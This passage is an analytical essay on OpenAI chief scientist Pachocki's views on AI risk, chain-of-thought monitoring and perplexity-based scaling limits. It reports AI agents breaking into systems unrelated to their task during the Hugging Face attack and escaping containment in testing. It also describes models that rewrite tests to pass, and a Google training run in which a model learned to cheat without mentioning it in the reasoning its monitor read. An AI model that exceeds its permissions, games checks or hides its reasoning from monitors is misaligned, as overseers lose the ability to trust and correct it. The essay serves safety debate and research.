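The failure to contain models during testing is closer to Pachocki's responsibilities because it happened in the research environment. The loss of Korbak and Balesni is also closer to his responsibilities, as both had studied whether people could still monitor a model's chain of thought. Korbak had worked on why this was becoming harder with Astra-class models, a problem Pachocki had raised publicly. The three did not blame Pachocki for their dismissal. In their letter, they quoted his warning that such monitoring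 is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction" and urged OpenAI to act on it.

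## What does Pachocki say about AI risk, and does the case for slowing down hold?

Pachocki had made the argument behind that warning in his September essay, *An Alien Mind*. He expects that AI systems could increasingly drive their own development within a few years, while nobody has a dependable way to give them human values or to check whether they have those values. He therefore wants AI companies to slow down until they share safety standards. This is a strong case for slowing down together, but a weaker defence of OpenAI's own course, because OpenAI is still building towards the kind of AI he warns about and decides for itself when to stop.

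His interviews earlier in the year had a different emphasis. In March he explained how an automated AI researcher could transform research. In April, on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, he discussed mathematics and physics benchmarks as stand-ins for general intelligence, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. By September he was writing that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but was prioritizing recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research because they were more urgent. The April conversation also covered alignment, so he does not seem to have reversed his views.

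### Why alignment is hard to check

Pachocki starts with how AI is made. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually explain what it does. They produce a language model by repeating one simple adjustment an enormous number of times, so the model is, in his words, "grown more than designed". Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists can in a brain, but can't fully explain its behaviour. He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

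A system made this way may be very capable without having anything like human motives. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to achieve the goal in front of it) from value alignment (whether it keeps to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when someone tries to trick it). Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its storage bill. An agent with goal alignment will try to cut the bill. If it also has value alignment, it won't delete the only backup of the customers' records to do so, even though nobody mentioned backups. Pachocki admits that the two overlap, since understanding a request often means working out what the person cares about. He considers value alignment more important in the long run.

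The hard part is generalisation, which here means applying the values learned in training to situations that training did not include. As models improve, people give them less familiar work, some of it alongside other AIs. Pachocki adds that future systems must keep human values whether or not they believe someone is supervising them. This is difficult to test because testing is a kind of supervision.

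Developers have two main ways to train for alignment, and Pachocki names a weakness in each. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually by having another AI score the model's actions against written principles. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking into systems that had nothing to do with their task.

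Developers can also influence a model's behaviour through the text it learns from, by adding examples of good conduct or steering the model towards the well-behaved characters already there. But if they then train it hard on difficult goals, it can learn motivated reasoning, in which its thoughts still sound principled but favour whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

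No theory predicts how either kind of training will generalise, and Pachocki doubts that people will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that checking whether alignment worked is arguably more important than the training methods. That seems right, though while tests can prove that something is wrong, passing them gives little evidence about situations the testers didn't think of.

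### Reading the chain of thought

OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring for this checking. Suppose a developer asks a reasoning model to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the model writes in its chain of thought that the bug is difficult and that it could simply change the tests. A second model reads this and flags it, even if the finished program looks fine. As long as training rewards only the result, the model gets no extra reward for leaving its plan out of the chain of thought.

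Now suppose the developer also penalises the model whenever the monitor finds such a thought. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating without writing about it, and the monitor cannot distinguish between the two. OpenAI therefore tries not to train on the reasoning itself. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users to protect it from this kind of pressure. He adds in a footnote that a secondary reason was to make it harder for others to train their models on o1's reasoning.

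Google tested this danger when it mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. Dragan and Popa (2026) described the training run in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Over the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of its cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

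Anyone watching only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

Even developers who know the rule sometimes break it by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic trained against the model's chain of thought in around 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least the company's second such accident. Redwood argues that this significantly reduces confidence in what the model's reasoning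 reveals.

Better discipline would not be enough, because Pachocki gives three reasons why the tool is weakening anyway:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line around the reasoning they are trying to leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
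- Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much smarter even when they write no steps at all. A model that once needed a page of working to plan a break-in might eventually need none, and a monitor would have nothing to read.

Pachocki thinks developers may be able to overcome these problems. OpenAI is looking for ways to keep the reasoning readable, and for monitors that can also examine activity inside the network. But his last reason makes it hard to justify continuing at full speed. If better pretraining makes written reasoning less necessary, companies that keep scaling are weakening their main safety check before they have a replacement.

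### Slowing down while still building

In July 2026, Pachocki signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). In September he added that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies shared safety bars, which are conditions they must meet before developing a model further. He wanted these bars to grow out of companies' existing commitments, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and to become mandatory. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He also called on governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority.

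The proposals complement each other, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But Pachocki does not propose stopping altogether, mainly because he thinks AI is needed for defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he sees a "narrow window" in which to use the best ones to secure critical systems first. He expects that people will later need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time.

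Kahn calls this circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The objection is fair for a future AI defender that people would have to trust to act on its own. It is less convincing for a model that finds a flaw in a browser, because engineers can check the repair without trusting the model that suggested it. But using AI to repair browsers doesn't justify automating AI research. Pachocki himself warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

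The plan for the automated researcher is circular in a more serious way. OpenAI wants this system to help solve alignment and monitoring, but people would need to monitor it well to trust its answers. Pachocki replies that safety research has usually advanced along with AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only because of reasoning models. He wants people to stay involved and to build a safety case for each more capable system.

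This could work for results that are easier to check than to produce. If the automated researcher proposes a new monitor, people can test it on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, but not on future models more capable than any they have, so the generalisation problem remains. A misaligned automated researcher might also design a monitor that misses the researcher's own faults. The plan is therefore reasonable only if each system is weak enough for people to check its work and they have time to do so, which requires slowing down.

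OpenAI is nevertheless steering towards recursive self-improvement, as Pachocki openly says. He writes that the company believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but that he does not mean greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for the field as a whole. These positions are consistent, just as a country can build weapons while seeking a treaty to limit them. But every rival can give the same reason for continuing, and if they all do, nobody slows down.

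He responds to that problem by pledging that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The August halt shows that the company will accept some delay. But the essay does not specify what would make withholding necessary, and OpenAI would decide this itself, despite its stake in the outcome, while its competitors carried on.

Constantin also criticised the essay's timing, pointing out that it appeared three days after OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra and that its closing call read oddly coming from the person running research there. Pachocki had written that no lab could responsibly keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", which is compatible with releasing a finished model that OpenAI had already delayed. He also judged Astra significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That judgement is harder to assess because he reports in the same essay that OpenAI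 can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, which he still calls critical to studying Astra-class models.

### Perplexity as a limit

Pachocki made the idea of a limit more concrete on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that come next. The negative natural logs are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often quote the average itself, called the loss or log-perplexity.

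OpenAI measures this after pretraining, on code that it keeps out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the published results as evidence that pretraining is still improving. Those results run from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1.

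Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for training limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

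This measure is attractive because nobody has to guess the danger in advance. A test for hacking or bioweapons can miss an ability that no one thought to look for, whereas a fall in perplexity is a general warning that new abilities may be coming. The measure also has an advantage over a cap on computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but thought it much better than computing power alone, because developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of computing power.

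Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and suggested perplexity as a measure. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each step up, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

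Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that moves can still bind a company if the conditions for moving it are specific and someone else decides whether the company has met them. But The Rupture Brief found no provision for outside checks in either the perplexity essay or Altman and Brockman's proposal. Companies may also find it hard to agree. In October, just after Altman took employees through three proposals under discussion in the industry, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how difficult agreement was.

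### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

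A limit on loss alone would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 alike, even though o1 is more capable. The Rupture Brief reported that the two models have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but that GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. The difference in scores came from training after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that Pachocki and Sidor had helped to develop.

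Kaplan warned that relying more on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki gives a reason to agree when he writes that hard training on difficult goals can teach a model to bend its principles. His reference to "other measurements" allows for a second limit covering reinforcement learning, but he has yet to say what it would be. Perplexity may be more useful for the narrower purpose of helping to indicate when chain-of-thought monitoring is about to stop working, because it tracks the improvement in pretraining that lets models do more without written reasoning.

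Losses are also hard to compare across companies, because each company measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. In the example above, the model divided the passage into three tokens and gave it a probability of 1/64, so its perplexity was 4. Another model that gave the passage the same probability but divided it into six tokens would have a perplexity of 2, although it had predicted the text no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are.

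Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same hidden text. It would be harder to stop them from gaming the limit. A company might, for example, leave most code out of pretraining and teach it later, so that its model did badly on the test and stayed within the limit. Only someone with access to the training process could detect that, so a perplexity limit would depend on outside evaluators or auditors. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing such evaluators inside the companies, and Pachocki had suggested third-party auditors in September.
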